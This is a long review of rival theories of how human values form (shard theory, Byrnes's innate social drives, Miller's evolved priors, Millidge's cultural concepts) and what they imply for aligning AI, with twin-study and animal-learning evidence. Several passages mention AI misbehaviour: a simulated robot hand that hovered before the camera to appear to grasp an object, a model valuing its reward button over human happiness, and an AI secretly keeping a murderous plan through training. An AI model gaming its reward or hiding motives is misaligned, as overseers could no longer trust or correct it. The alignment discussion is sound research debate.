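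This explains how a taste could produce a value that is about something in the world, but it is less clear whether the value would last. *Social drives 1* argues that a desire persists only if it captures a real pattern in the reward function. That is a problem for a value built on a crude smile detector, since photographs and cartoons can also set it off, and a learner that kept updating might come to care more about smiles than about friends. Pope and Turner's partial answer is that someone who refuses the wire never has the experiences that would change her mind, though this protects her only against changes she foresees.

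### Why context matters

To explain how crude rewards could teach kindness as well as a liking for juice, Pope and Turner suggest that the genome might supply a crude smile detector and a tendency to look at things with relatively large eyes. When an adult helps a lost child find her parents and the child smiles, credit assignment strengthens both the decision to help and the concern for the child's safety that came with it, because both reliably go with smiles. On this account, people can learn to care about a child's safety without an innate circuit that detects safety.

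On this account, a value is strongest in situations like those in which it was learned. Turner, for example, finds that he is keener to make plans with friends when he is already with them. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the same sum to save a child far away. The philosopher Peter Singer uses this comparison to argue that we should give more. Pope and Turner think it shows where concern for children comes from, since most of the rewards that built that concern came face to face. The same explanation would also cover why people don't offer ten times as much money to protect ten times as many children.

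Shard theory can also explain why some people avoid the sweets aisle. If they always gave sweets and health the same relative weight, they could walk down the aisle and decide there. Instead, they know that seeing sweets will strengthen the shard that favours eating them, so they plan a route that keeps sweets out of sight.

Most of these explanations were devised after the facts were known. Pope and Turner try to show that their theory can't explain just anything by inventing a false claim, that tall sunflowers make people timid, and pointing out that no plausible history of rewards would produce such a habit. This shows only that the theory can rule out absurd claims. They also admit that one experiment on sunk costs in pigeons seems to contradict their account, and that they leave out moral reasoning, imitation and much of what people absorb from their culture. They don't explain how something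 that predicts reward, such as a bakery where people get sugar, becomes rewarding itself. The drowning child example doesn't distinguish their theory from Byrnes's, because the circuit he proposes depends on how much bodily arousal an encounter causes, so it would also favour the child in front of you.

### The inference to AI

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, presents the theory as an account of any system, human or artificial, that learns by reinforcement. If rewards that are simple functions of sense data are enough to make people care about one another, a designer's reward function doesn't have to define kindness exactly, as long as the reward arrives often enough when the learner is acting on the right concepts.

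Pope goes further in his AXRP interview. He thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces each point of colour more accurately than a second painter could, but the painter's copy also has brushstrokes and the smell of paint, which the photographer may not have known to record. Nobody has a complete list of what people value, so copying the process has a better chance of capturing what the list would miss. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a camera offers finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope replied that the analogy fails there, because deep learning is so far the only method that can build a capable system.

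Whether AI training resembles human learning depends on what counts as the same process. Pope stresses that both brains and language models learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement to direct what they have learned. He welcomed a 2023 experiment that applied human preferences throughout pretraining, instead of only at the end, because rewards act on people throughout their lives. But a copy of the human process would arguably include a child's rewards and social surroundings, and current training reproduces neither.

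Critics pointed out that shard theory makes human upbringing look much like training a model on human approval, which has known failures. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Defenders reply that if the theory is true, this kind of reinforcement is the only process known to have produced human-compatible values, so anyone who argues that it can't work in AI has to explain why it worked in people. This is a fair demand, but the reply works only if human rewards really are crude, which is the point in dispute.

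### What developers control and evolution could not

Many pessimists about AI reason from evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, so AI may also end up with aims its makers never intended. Pope objects that evolution and AI developers act on different levels of a learning system.

| Level | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
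| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Connection strengths in the network |
| Produces behaviour in the moment | Neural activity | Network activity |

Evolution can change only the top row. It built a circuit that rewards sugar but could not control what each person ate. Ice cream did not exist while the circuit was evolving, so selection could not stop people from liking it. AI developers, by contrast, also choose what the system experiences and which outputs earn a reward, and training adjusts the middle row directly. Pope says that developers who don't want a system to form a habit should not reward it. He concedes that this is harder than it sounds, because developers often use a reward model whose quirks they don't know.

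He also argues that evolution could not have given people a desire for reproductive success itself, because ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for rewards to strengthen. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts of human values from its training text, and rewards can strengthen those concepts.

A related worry is the "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities leap ahead while the methods that kept the AI's aims in line stop working. People who expect it often point to how quickly human culture overtook biological evolution. Pope explains that speed with a rough calculation. A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster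 than genes. To repeat this, developers would have to build a learner whose objective makes no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that oversees it, and then leave it unsupervised. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The essay gives good reason not to predict AI's failure from evolution's. It is weaker evidence that AI training will succeed, because developers can make mistakes that evolution could not.

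By the end of 2023, Pope had shifted his focus from how people acquire values to how much control developers have over AI. In the essay "AI is easy to control", he and Nora Belrose argued that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably considerate. Because developers can inspect and alter every connection in a network, the two expected them to do better than parents. Pope and Belrose also argued that moral values can't be very complex, since children learn them within a few years. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

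### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that human innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network. He guesses that the part concerned with compassion and the like would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. But he argues that this simplicity doesn't help when nobody knows what those lines are.

He also explains differently why upbringing works. He finds the claim that we use crude tools to shape children into kind adults almost as absurd as the claim that we use crude tools to give them four-chambered hearts. Parents can do great damage by starving or isolating a child, but he gives evolution most of the credit when children turn out well. If he is right, clumsy parenting succeeds largely because of innate drives, so its success is little evidence about a learner that lacks them.

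The simplicity of the innate drives also doesn't show that a reward model will be accurate, because a reward model approximates adults' preferences, not the drives. The innate drive behind laughter, for example, may be an odd rule about hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, while the reward model learns something closer to an adult's sense of humour. Byrnes allows that reward models may capture adult preferences well, but he wants optimists to argue for that directly.

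Byrnes and the optimists also disagree about hidden motives. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, training would tend to dismantle the plan and put its circuitry to better use. Byrnes answers that people can have a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without their brains erasing it. He suspects that the brain's reward prediction error makes much cruder changes than the method that adjusts every connection in an artificial network. If so, an AI built more like a brain would lose one advantage that Pope and Belrose rely on. Belrose was unconvinced and asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

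### Searching for the drives by experiment

Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's reply, suggested that simplicity matters because it makes an unknown rule easier to find. Developers can experiment on artificial minds and look inside them, so working out how to produce human-like drives should take less theory and less trial and error if the drives are simple than if they are intricate. Pope and Belrose had already pointed out that such experiments are easy to run. A developer can reset a model's memory, repeat a test under identical conditions and compare many versions of an intervention, which no psychologist can do with a child.

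Byrnes objected that an AI that kept learning, as people do, would be a different system after reading the morning newspaper, so earlier test results would be open to question. Sotala thought this too strong, because someone who had spent a year observing Sotala's mind and running controlled tests on it would still predict most of what Sotala did after breakfast. Belrose proposed letting the AI learn for a while in various environments as part of the experiment. Byrnes then compared a future AI to a capable generalist hired to figure out one new field after another. He worries about changes that take place over years, which a standard test before release would not cover.

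The objection is therefore weaker against a model whose connections developers freeze before release. Byrnes finds many of the optimists' claims plausible if future AI is trained like today's language models, though he also finds some pessimistic accounts of that case plausible. He doesn't expect the most powerful systems to be trained that way.

Even with a frozen model, experiments have to separate values that look alike. Sam Marks, another commenter, imagines a model that learned in pretraining that its human overseers press a thumbs-up button. Throughout later training, the button is pressed exactly when the person is happy. The model could come to value the button press or the person's happiness, and Marks sees no clear reason to expect the second. The juice example is less reassuring here. The baby came to value juice partly because she had no concept of her reward circuit, but a language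 model can read about its own reward before it receives any. Marks adds that people with addictions already seem to form drives around their reward circuitry.

Copying the human drives correctly might not be enough either. Seth Herd, a third commenter, argues that the drives may be simple to write down but still depend on the ordinary human childhood they evolved for. Marks similarly argues that people learn to cooperate partly because they live among others of roughly equal ability, so AI systems that deal mostly with other AI systems might learn to care about one another and not about us.

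Byrnes has continued to search for code that would give an AI good prosocial motives, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he wrote after years on the problem, still describes it as unsolved. He had spent most of those years working out how the human drives operate, and only the last four months directly on how to apply them to AI.

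## Two views that give reward a smaller part: evolved priors and culture

Byrnes, Pope and Turner disagree about how detailed the innate rewards are, but all three explain a person's values mainly by what that person has found rewarding. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks Pope and Turner underrate evolution, which, besides innate rewards, shaped what people notice, what they learn easily and at what age they learn it. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that people get most of their values from society, as concepts learned largely through language, and that these concepts are only loosely tied to hunger, pain and other innate drives.

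### Miller's case against the blank slate

In October 2022 Miller published a critique of shard theory, which he described as a relatively blank-slate theory. Shard theory does include innate rewards, but Miller pointed out that blank-slate theories usually do, and that even the strictest behaviourists of the last century accepted that sugar is innately rewarding. He objected that Pope and Turner allowed for only a few crude rewards, common to everyone and present at birth, and left the rest to experience. Evolutionary psychologists instead propose many specialised adaptations for problems such as choosing a mate, recognising kin and avoiding predators.

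Pope and Turner argued that the genome can't wire a fear directly to the concept of death, because it has no information about where in the brain that concept will form. Miller replied that genes build hearts and hands without a plan of the finished organ. Genes that happen to build a better version spread, and nobody fully understands how genes build a finger either. One commenter thought this reply confused selection with development. Evolution can favour people who avoid death, but that doesn't explain how the fear develops in a growing brain. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of death or a desire for banknotes.

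Miller also disputes the usual distinction between learning and growth. Lungs develop properly only in air with the right mix of gases, yet nobody says that lungs learn their structure from the atmosphere. He credits the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with the general point that the genome can leave out information about anything every child is sure to encounter. It need not encode everything about gravity or cause and effect, because children everywhere drop things and watch them fall. If this is right, people with different upbringings may end up with similar values partly because evolution produced learners who draw similar lessons from what all upbringings have in common.

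Miller still gives inherited rewards a role. He interprets personality traits as differences in how rewarding people find certain experiences, so an extravert finds company more rewarding and a conscientious person finds order more rewarding. His main evidence against shard theory is that both these differences and differences in values are heritable.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences between its members:

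h² = variance due to genes ÷ total variance

It runs from 0 to 1. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. Let A be the genetic share of the variation, C the share due to the environment that twins have in common, and E the rest. Then, on the simplest assumptions,

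correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives A. E is whatever makes identical twins differ, such as having separate friends. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* explains that E also includes measurement error and random biological noise during development.

Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study of adult male twins, 169 identical pairs and 104 fraternal, who rated how religious they were. The ratings correlated at 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. The equations give A = 2 × (0.62 − 0.42) = 0.40, C = 0.22 and E = 0.38. The study's own statistical model gave similar estimates of 44% for genes and 18% for the shared environment.

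Studies of values usually follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four groups: self-transcendence (concern for others), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change, and conservation (tradition, security and conformity). *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less.

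These differences appear in childhood. In the first such study of children, *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Each child sorted 20 cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others, from "very important" to "not at all important". Genes accounted for 29% of the variation in self-transcendence, 47% in self-enhancement and 31% in conservation, but for none of the variation in openness to change.

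The remaining share, E, ranged from 53% to 81%. So even identical twins raised in the same home, the human version of a repeated training run, can differ considerably in their priorities. Some of that difference must be measurement error, since a seven-year-old may sort the cartoons differently from one day to the next.

### Why a heritable value need not be hardwired

Twin studies can't measure what people have in common, which is the main thing that innate rewards are supposed to explain. Heritability describes differences between people, so a value that the genome fixed identically in everyone would have a heritability of zero. Similarly, genes build eyes, but the number of eyes a person has is barely heritable, because nearly everyone is born with two and most people who have one lost the other through injury or illness. The Israeli test also could not have detected a shared value, because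 it allowed each child exactly two "very important" cartoons. It measured which values a child put first, not how much the child cared about any of them.

High heritability also doesn't imply an innate circuit. One of Miller's readers pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable because height is. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, asked whether belief in Marxism is an inherited trait, and suggested that much of what people inherit is settings such as the strength of curiosity or the timing of learning. Most of these settings are evolved priors in the terms used here. A gene might also affect a trait through a reward, the body or the company a person attracts, and the twin equations combine all these routes in A.

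"Heritability" is easily misunderstood because scientists use the word in two very different senses, as Gamma and Liebrenz observe in *Rethinking heritability*. It can mean the technical ratio or the ordinary biological idea of traits passing from one generation to the next. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating the ratio as a fixed biological property of a trait.

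Heritability depends partly on which population researchers sample. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, note that earlier twin studies of well-being found almost no effect of the shared environment, but looked within countries and so left out differences between national averages. For example, if a value has a variance of 1 within each of two equally large countries, and half of that variance is genetic, its heritability in each country is 0.5. If culture alone puts one country's average at −1 and the other's at +1, pooling the two raises the total variance to 2 while the genetic part stays at 0.5, so the heritability falls to 0.25. Miller's evidence that families matter little is therefore compatible with a large role for national culture.

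Cultural inheritance can also look genetic. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, if parents pass on habits about as strongly as they pass on genes, one influential type of model can't separate cultural from genetic inheritance without data on families split up by adoption or fostering. Such data exist for some attitudes. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism among twins who grew up apart, which makes it hard to attribute all of the resemblance to a shared home, though it doesn't identify the mechanism.

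Byrnes considers the number useful for narrower purposes. In his guide *Heritability*, he discusses using it to guess a person's adult traits from their family history and to judge whether a change in parenting is likely to have much effect.

### The replies, and why genetic influence can grow with age

Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory is about how genes influence traits, not how much, and would rule out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner added that the theory allows reward circuits to differ between the sexes or change over a lifetime.

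Miller had also cited brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, which he thought contradicted the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes answered that the claim applies only at a fine scale, since innate large-scale wiring biases each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern. He compared the cortex to an artificial network for recognising images, whose designers decide which layers connect to which before it has learned anything. Byrnes thus concedes a good deal to Miller, but in his view genes shape how the cortex is set up to learn and don't supply ready-made ideas.

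Miller also had a more pointed objection, based on age. He reasoned that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, experience should gradually outweigh them and heritability should fall, but for several traits it rises. The men in the religiousness study also rated how religious they had been as adolescents. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed the religious values of the same people into young adulthood, and *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* gives figures for general mental ability from 11,000 pairs of twins.

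| Trait | Heritability when younger | Heritability when older |
|---|---|---|
| Religiousness in men | 12% (adolescence, from memory) | 44% (average age 33) |
| Religious values | 29% (adolescence) | 41% (young adulthood) |
| General mental ability | 41% (age 9) | 66% (age 17) |

*Genetics and intelligence differences* puts the heritability of intelligence at only about 20% in infancy, and *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* notes that the heritability of altruism also tends to rise with age. The change is most dramatic for political attitudes. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) found no genetic influence on them in childhood or adolescence, when the influence of the shared family environment grew. In their early twenties, people who had left their parents' home showed a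 sizeable genetic influence, which then remained stable through adult life.

Byrnes found the rise unsurprising. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* he holds both that people's personalities are largely predictable from their genes and that their goals develop by reinforcement learning within a lifetime. Both can be true if people inherit different reward functions. His example is Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her but who never hears any as a sheltered child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually she comes across those ideas and likes them. Her genes haven't changed, but she has had time to find ideas that match her innate rewards. Some rewards also begin later in life, as sexual desire does at puberty.

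A toy calculation shows how heritability can rise while the inherited leaning stays the same. Let g be a person's inherited leaning, u the accidental influence of upbringing, and p the weight that the leaning has gained through experience, so that the person's value is p·g + (1 − p)·u. If g and u vary equally between people and are unrelated, the heritability of the value is p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²). It is 10% when p is 0.25, 50% when p is 0.5 and 90% when p is 0.75.

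The leaning g need not be a reward. People who inherited a tendency to notice certain things, or to learn certain subjects quickly, would also drift towards what suits them. So the rise with age refutes the simple prediction that Miller attributed to shard theory, but it doesn't show whether people inherit a reward or a prior. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what sort of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

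The rise may also be less general than either man assumed. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured authoritarianism and the preference for a hierarchy of social groups, and predicted that the genetic share would be larger in the older twins. The genetic share did not differ significantly between age groups for either attitude. For authoritarianism, the influence of environments that twins share with each other but not with other siblings did grow, perhaps because twins talk politics together and have friends in common. The study isn't decisive, as it measured each attitude with only four questions and had limited power to detect differences between age groups. But it concerns the attitude in Byrnes's example, and it doesn't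 support the story of Alice.

### Learning that comes prepared

Animal experiments give firmer evidence for evolved priors than twin studies do, because the experimenter can keep the reward or punishment constant and change only what the animal has to learn. When an animal learns some associations much more readily than others, psychologists call it prepared learning.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click whenever a rat licked it. Some groups of ten rats became ill after drinking, from X-rays or a dose of lithium chloride, and other groups of ten received an electric shock. They then tested the flavour separately from the light and click. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank readily when only the light and click were present. Shocked rats drank the flavoured water readily but avoided water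 paired with the light and click.

A learner with one general rule should have connected both cues to whatever followed them. In temporal difference learning, the punishment produced the same error whether the rat was learning about the flavour or the light, so the difference must lie in the learning fraction α. Suppose illness counts as r = −1 and each cue is taken by itself. After three bouts of illness, the flavour's value falls to −0.875 if its α is 0.5, while the light's value falls only to −0.03 if its α is 0.01. Poisons usually come in food and have a taste, so a brain with these settings will learn sooner which foods to avoid.

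In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found the same selectivity in one-day-old rats, which had not eaten the many meals from which adults might have learned that stomach trouble goes with tastes. Illness made the pups avoid a taste but not a texture, and shock made them avoid a texture but not a taste. Miller points to another peculiarity of this learning, that an animal can associate a food with nausea that starts minutes or hours after the meal.

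Fear of snakes suggests that priors also guide what animals learn from one another. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory generally show little fear of snakes. In 1984 Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react in fear to real and toy snakes, and five of the six acquired an intense fear that had not faded three months later. To test whether monkeys would learn any fear this way, Michael Cook and Mineka edited videotapes for a study published in 1989 so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, some flowers or a toy rabbit. Four groups of monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Only the groups that saw the snake or crocodile became afraid of the object they saw.

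The bias seems specific to fear, rather than a result of the monkeys paying less attention to flowers. In later experiments, Cook and Mineka used the snake and flower videos as cues in puzzles that monkeys solved for food, and the monkeys learned equally fast with either.

A theory with only crude rewards and general learning has difficulty explaining these results, which are what Miller would expect. But reward still plays a part. The rats learned because illness and shock are innately unpleasant, and the monkeys probably learned because the sight of a terrified monkey is. The prior determined which cue the innate signal made frightening. A reader's comment on *Heritability* suggests that people similarly inherit extra attention to snakes and spiders, rather than a fear of them, and that this attention makes a fear easier to learn. Byrnes suspects that the brainstem also has a detector for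 the way snakes slither, but he admits that he can't prove it, partly because experimenters nearly always use still photographs.

These cases all involve dangers that animals faced for millions of years. They are not direct evidence that people are similarly prepared to learn honesty or loyalty, although an infant's early bias towards faces would steer some of its learning towards other people.

### Millidge on values as learned concepts

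In a 2023 essay, Millidge tried to explain values such as honesty and loyalty. He called the essay speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", though he believed the core of it. He accepts that people learn some things from primary rewards through an old system in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. This system produces habits and strongly motivates people when they are hungry or cold. But most adults in rich countries satisfy these needs easily, and primary rewards then become too sparse to determine how they spend an afternoon or what they do with their lives.

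In Millidge's view, prediction fills the gap. The cortex learns to predict what a person will see and hear, and much of what people hear is speech about how to behave. Parents teach children values, and adults constantly judge one another by them. A learner that predicts this speech well will develop clear concepts of fairness, loyalty and cowardice, for much the same reason that it develops a concept of a chair. When no urgent need determines what people do, they ask themselves what they should do, and the learned model produces an answer based on their culture.

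Understanding a value is not yet caring about it. Millidge's account bridges the gap in several steps:

1. Praise and blame attach good or bad feeling to a few central concepts, such as "right" and "good".
2. The feeling spreads to neighbouring concepts, because the brain estimates how good something is partly from its similarity to other things.
3. The cortex sends these estimates back to the regions that produce dopamine, so that acting on a valued concept can itself serve as a reward.
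4. Those rewards train the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in habits of thought that fit the value.

The second step assumes that the brain stores concepts in something like a space, with related concepts close together. In an invented example, two numbers describe each concept, and the first alone determines how good it feels. A person strongly approves of one policy, at (0.8, 0.6), and feels little about another, at (0.1, 0.99). Because her friends keep mentioning the two together, the second policy moves to (0.5, 0.87). She now feels better about it, at 0.5 instead of 0.1, although nobody rewarded her for supporting it and she never considered any arguments. Millidge thinks this explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, and why propaganda can work by repetition alone.

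His account would explain why people's values contradict each other, vary with the situation and can change after one conversation. It would also explain why people often fail to live up to the values they profess. He says this happens when old habits, trained by primary rewards, override concepts. But he chose the theory to fit these facts, and he describes no experiment that could have contradicted it.

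Behaviour genetics gives the theory mixed support. Researchers compared the values of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 with those of their parents, attributed the resemblance mainly to shared genes, and found no evidence of further parental influence. This counts against the idea that children acquire values from what their parents tell them, but less so against the idea that they acquire them from society at large, since such studies compare families that mostly share a language and a country. Kandler and colleagues did find that parents influence their children's authoritarianism beyond the genes they pass on, but found no such influence on the preference for group hierarchy.

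### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes welcomed the essay but rejected its claim that primary rewards become inactive in a comfortable adult. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants status, and Byrnes puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. If he is right, innate social rewards are most active in the situations where Millidge thinks culture takes over from reward.

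The objection is about more than labels, because cultural learning requires a child who hears many people praise many things to care more about some of those people than others. Byrnes's Approval Reward offers a reason, because it makes some people's approval matter more than others'. Millidge says that people give more weight to sources for which they feel an affinity, but he doesn't explain where the affinity comes from. The first step in Millidge's account also depends on praise feeling good and blame feeling bad. On Byrnes's reading, culture determines which concepts a person learns to value, while innate social rewards explain why the person values any of them.

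Byrnes gives his own integrity as an example. He supposes that social drives and the situations he happened to be in led him to think it good to act with integrity. The desire is now his own and no longer just a means to an end. Millidge could describe the result in almost the same words, but they differ over whether a learner with no social drives would have developed the same desire.

Byrnes and Millidge also explain differently why people's behaviour doesn't match the values they profess. In an example Byrnes borrows from the blogger Scott Alexander, a person intends to study Swahili but doesn't, because thinking about studying it feels good and actually studying it feels bad. Byrnes thinks professed values are tidier than behaviour because ordinary desires come from many sources, such as hunger, sex and laziness, while the wish to be a person with admirable desires comes mostly from the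 drive for status. Millidge agreed that people get primary rewards from status but doubted that such rewards directly explain most of what they do. He thinks more complex learned values come between the rewards and the behaviour.

Byrnes also questioned the emphasis on language. He pointed out that one word can have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. He added that some people struggle to put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner monologue than others. Millidge accepted this and said that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex. He thinks language shapes these concepts and mostly matches them.

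Part of their disagreement is about AI. Millidge thinks the values people would want an AI to have are concepts it could learn from text, so the hypothalamus is the wrong place to look for them. Byrnes replied that if he expected the most powerful AI to come from language models, he would probably agree and study something else.

### Removing a reward signal but keeping the upbringing

A hypothetical child lacks one innate signal, the one that makes other people's approval feel good, but has the same parents, language and school as before. Byrnes's high-functioning sociopaths are a similar case. The other predictions below are inferences from each position.

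| View | What the child would still learn | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: detailed innate rewards | What other people value, and how to talk about it | Little pride, shame or wish to follow norms for their own sake, and a weaker pull to adopt the surrounding culture at all |
| Pope and Turner: crude rewards and general learning | Attachment to people who reliably come with food, warmth and play | Social values more dependent on those other rewards, and strongest in the situations where they occurred |
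| Miller: an evolved learner | Skills and fears that rest on separate adaptations, such as recognising kin | Specific losses where the signal mattered, with inherited attention and timing still at work |
| Millidge: concepts learned from society | Most moral and political ideas, and a habit of asking what one should do | Weaker feeling behind the ideas, unless other sources of reward could attach to them |

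The four views would disagree much less about a signal such as the pleasure of sweetness. All four would expect a child without it to care less for sweets, though Millidge would add that the child might still insist on a cake at every birthday because a birthday is supposed to have one. They disagree more about approval because it might be either one reward among many or the means by which a child comes to share other people's values.

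A real case would be harder to interpret because the child's upbringing would also change. Parents smile and talk more to a baby who smiles back, and friends drift away from a child who doesn't care what they think. Kandler and colleagues describe how, in general, people's inherited dispositions affect how others treat them. Any difference in the child's values could then come from the missing signal or from the changed upbringing it caused.

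## How fixed circuits could act on concepts that are learned later

A signal that makes approval feel good has to switch on at the right moments. A simple circuit could detect a smile on a nearby face. The thought that an old teacher would be proud of you is harder to detect, because experience determines which cortical neurons carry it. Byrnes and Cannell call the difficulty of connecting innate circuits to learned concepts the symbol grounding problem. (Philosophers use the phrase more broadly, for the question of how symbols come to mean anything.) The rival accounts of human values first disagree on this problem, because innate rewards can be as detailed as Byrnes thinks only if innate circuits can respond to what a person is thinking.

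### Turner's argument

In 2022 Turner described an engineer who wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The trained network will probably have something like a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write a rule in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows before training which of the network's connections will encode trees. Turner argues that the same problem, which he calls information inaccessibility, applies to the genome. If the cortex starts out more or less random, the genome can't specify where the concept of death will form. Even the location of the broad region that handles language varies from person to person.

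The retina is different, because its output cells have predictable positions. The genome could wire a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger a reward, and Turner has no objection to circuits of that kind. He doubts that the genome can build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise. He says the same about thoughts of family, of cheating on a partner, of gaining power and of being scammed. Genes still affect how people think about all these things, but on his view they do it indirectly, through crude rewards, the layout of the brain and the settings of its learning. He concludes that at least one of three statements must be true:

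1. Engineers can overcome information inaccessibility in AI, and the genome has already overcome it in people.
2. The genome overcame it in a way that engineers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly reach most of the interesting things that go on in a human mind.

Turner believes the third. If he is right, people come to love their families without any innate circuit that recognises thoughts about family, and engineers might not need one either. The statements can also be true together. Several of his critics accept the third for most concepts but claim that evolution overcame the obstacle for a few.

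A fixed circuit could act on a learned concept if the concept formed in a predictable place. Most people's brains develop edge detectors in the same visual area, and perhaps the concept of a person forms at a standard position relative to them, where a circuit could connect to it. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind develop a very different arrangement of functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. If the circuit mattered much, people born blind would lack whatever concern for others it normally produces, and they do not. A critic replied that the relations between concepts might stay the same even when the physical layout differs. Turner grants a more important limit, that his example counts only against circuits that rely on a fixed location, and evolution might have produced another way to locate concepts.

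Turner considered this unlikely. He first put the chance below 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. These percentages are his subjective estimates. One reason for the last change was a 1950s dispute over whether newly hatched chicks peck innately, as the zoologist Konrad Lorenz had claimed. His critic Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and complained that the word "innate" had stopped people from investigating.

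One reader suggested looking for a gene whose only visible effect is on how its carriers think about a concept such as seeking power. Finding one would show that the genome can finely control the concept, even if indirectly. Pope replied that he and Turner already accept that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power. They want to know how genes do this, because engineers might be able to copy the mechanism.

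### Four ways round the obstacle

Byrnes's thought assessors are learned predictors that forecast innate signals. Each has inputs from much of the cortex, so it doesn't depend on where a concept forms. The concept of a bakery may sit in different places in your brain and mine, but in both of us it is active shortly before the taste of sugar, so the sweetness assessor comes to respond to it.

In Cannell's proposal, proxy matching, the innate circuit has a more temporary role. The genome builds a crude detector for a concept the brain will later learn. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the innate circuits can use this timing to find the learned concept and connect to it. The concept then replaces the detector. Cannell thinks this is why the older parts of the brain keep their own versions of senses that the cortex handles better.

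Timing could pick out a concept, as in this invented example. A detector for large moving things fires during 8 of a chick's first 20 minutes. Each minute that a learned pattern is active, its connection to the innate circuit grows by 0.1 if the detector is also firing and shrinks by 0.1 if it isn't. The pattern for the mother hen is active in 8 minutes, 7 of them with the detector, so its connection ends at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The pattern for grass is active in 10 minutes, 4 of them with the detector, so its connection ends at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The circuit now responds to the hen and ignores the grass.

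Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, calls the idea very much on the right track. But the two proposals differ in how easily values could change later in life. A thought assessor keeps learning from the innate signal, so a value that depends on the assessor could fade if the signal stopped following the thought. A concept that has replaced its detector should be much harder to dislodge.

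Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Turner had looked for the innate signals in the wrong place. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, and a single cell reliably grows into an elephant, so evolution had built elaborate controls for the body long before the cortex existed. Kulveit thinks evolution connected the cortex to those controls through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The genome sets a target such as "not hungry", and the brain learns whatever beliefs and actions keep the body on target. He calls such a target a fixed prior, though it works more like a primary reward than like the evolved priors of the previous section. The cortex learns to predict the body's reactions along with everything else, so when it forms the concept of a threatening stranger with a weapon, that concept is already linked to fear.

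Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older circuits. But he asked how anyone knows that the circuits give the genome access to abstract ideas. He also didn't see how signals about the state of the body would make love of family any easier to install.

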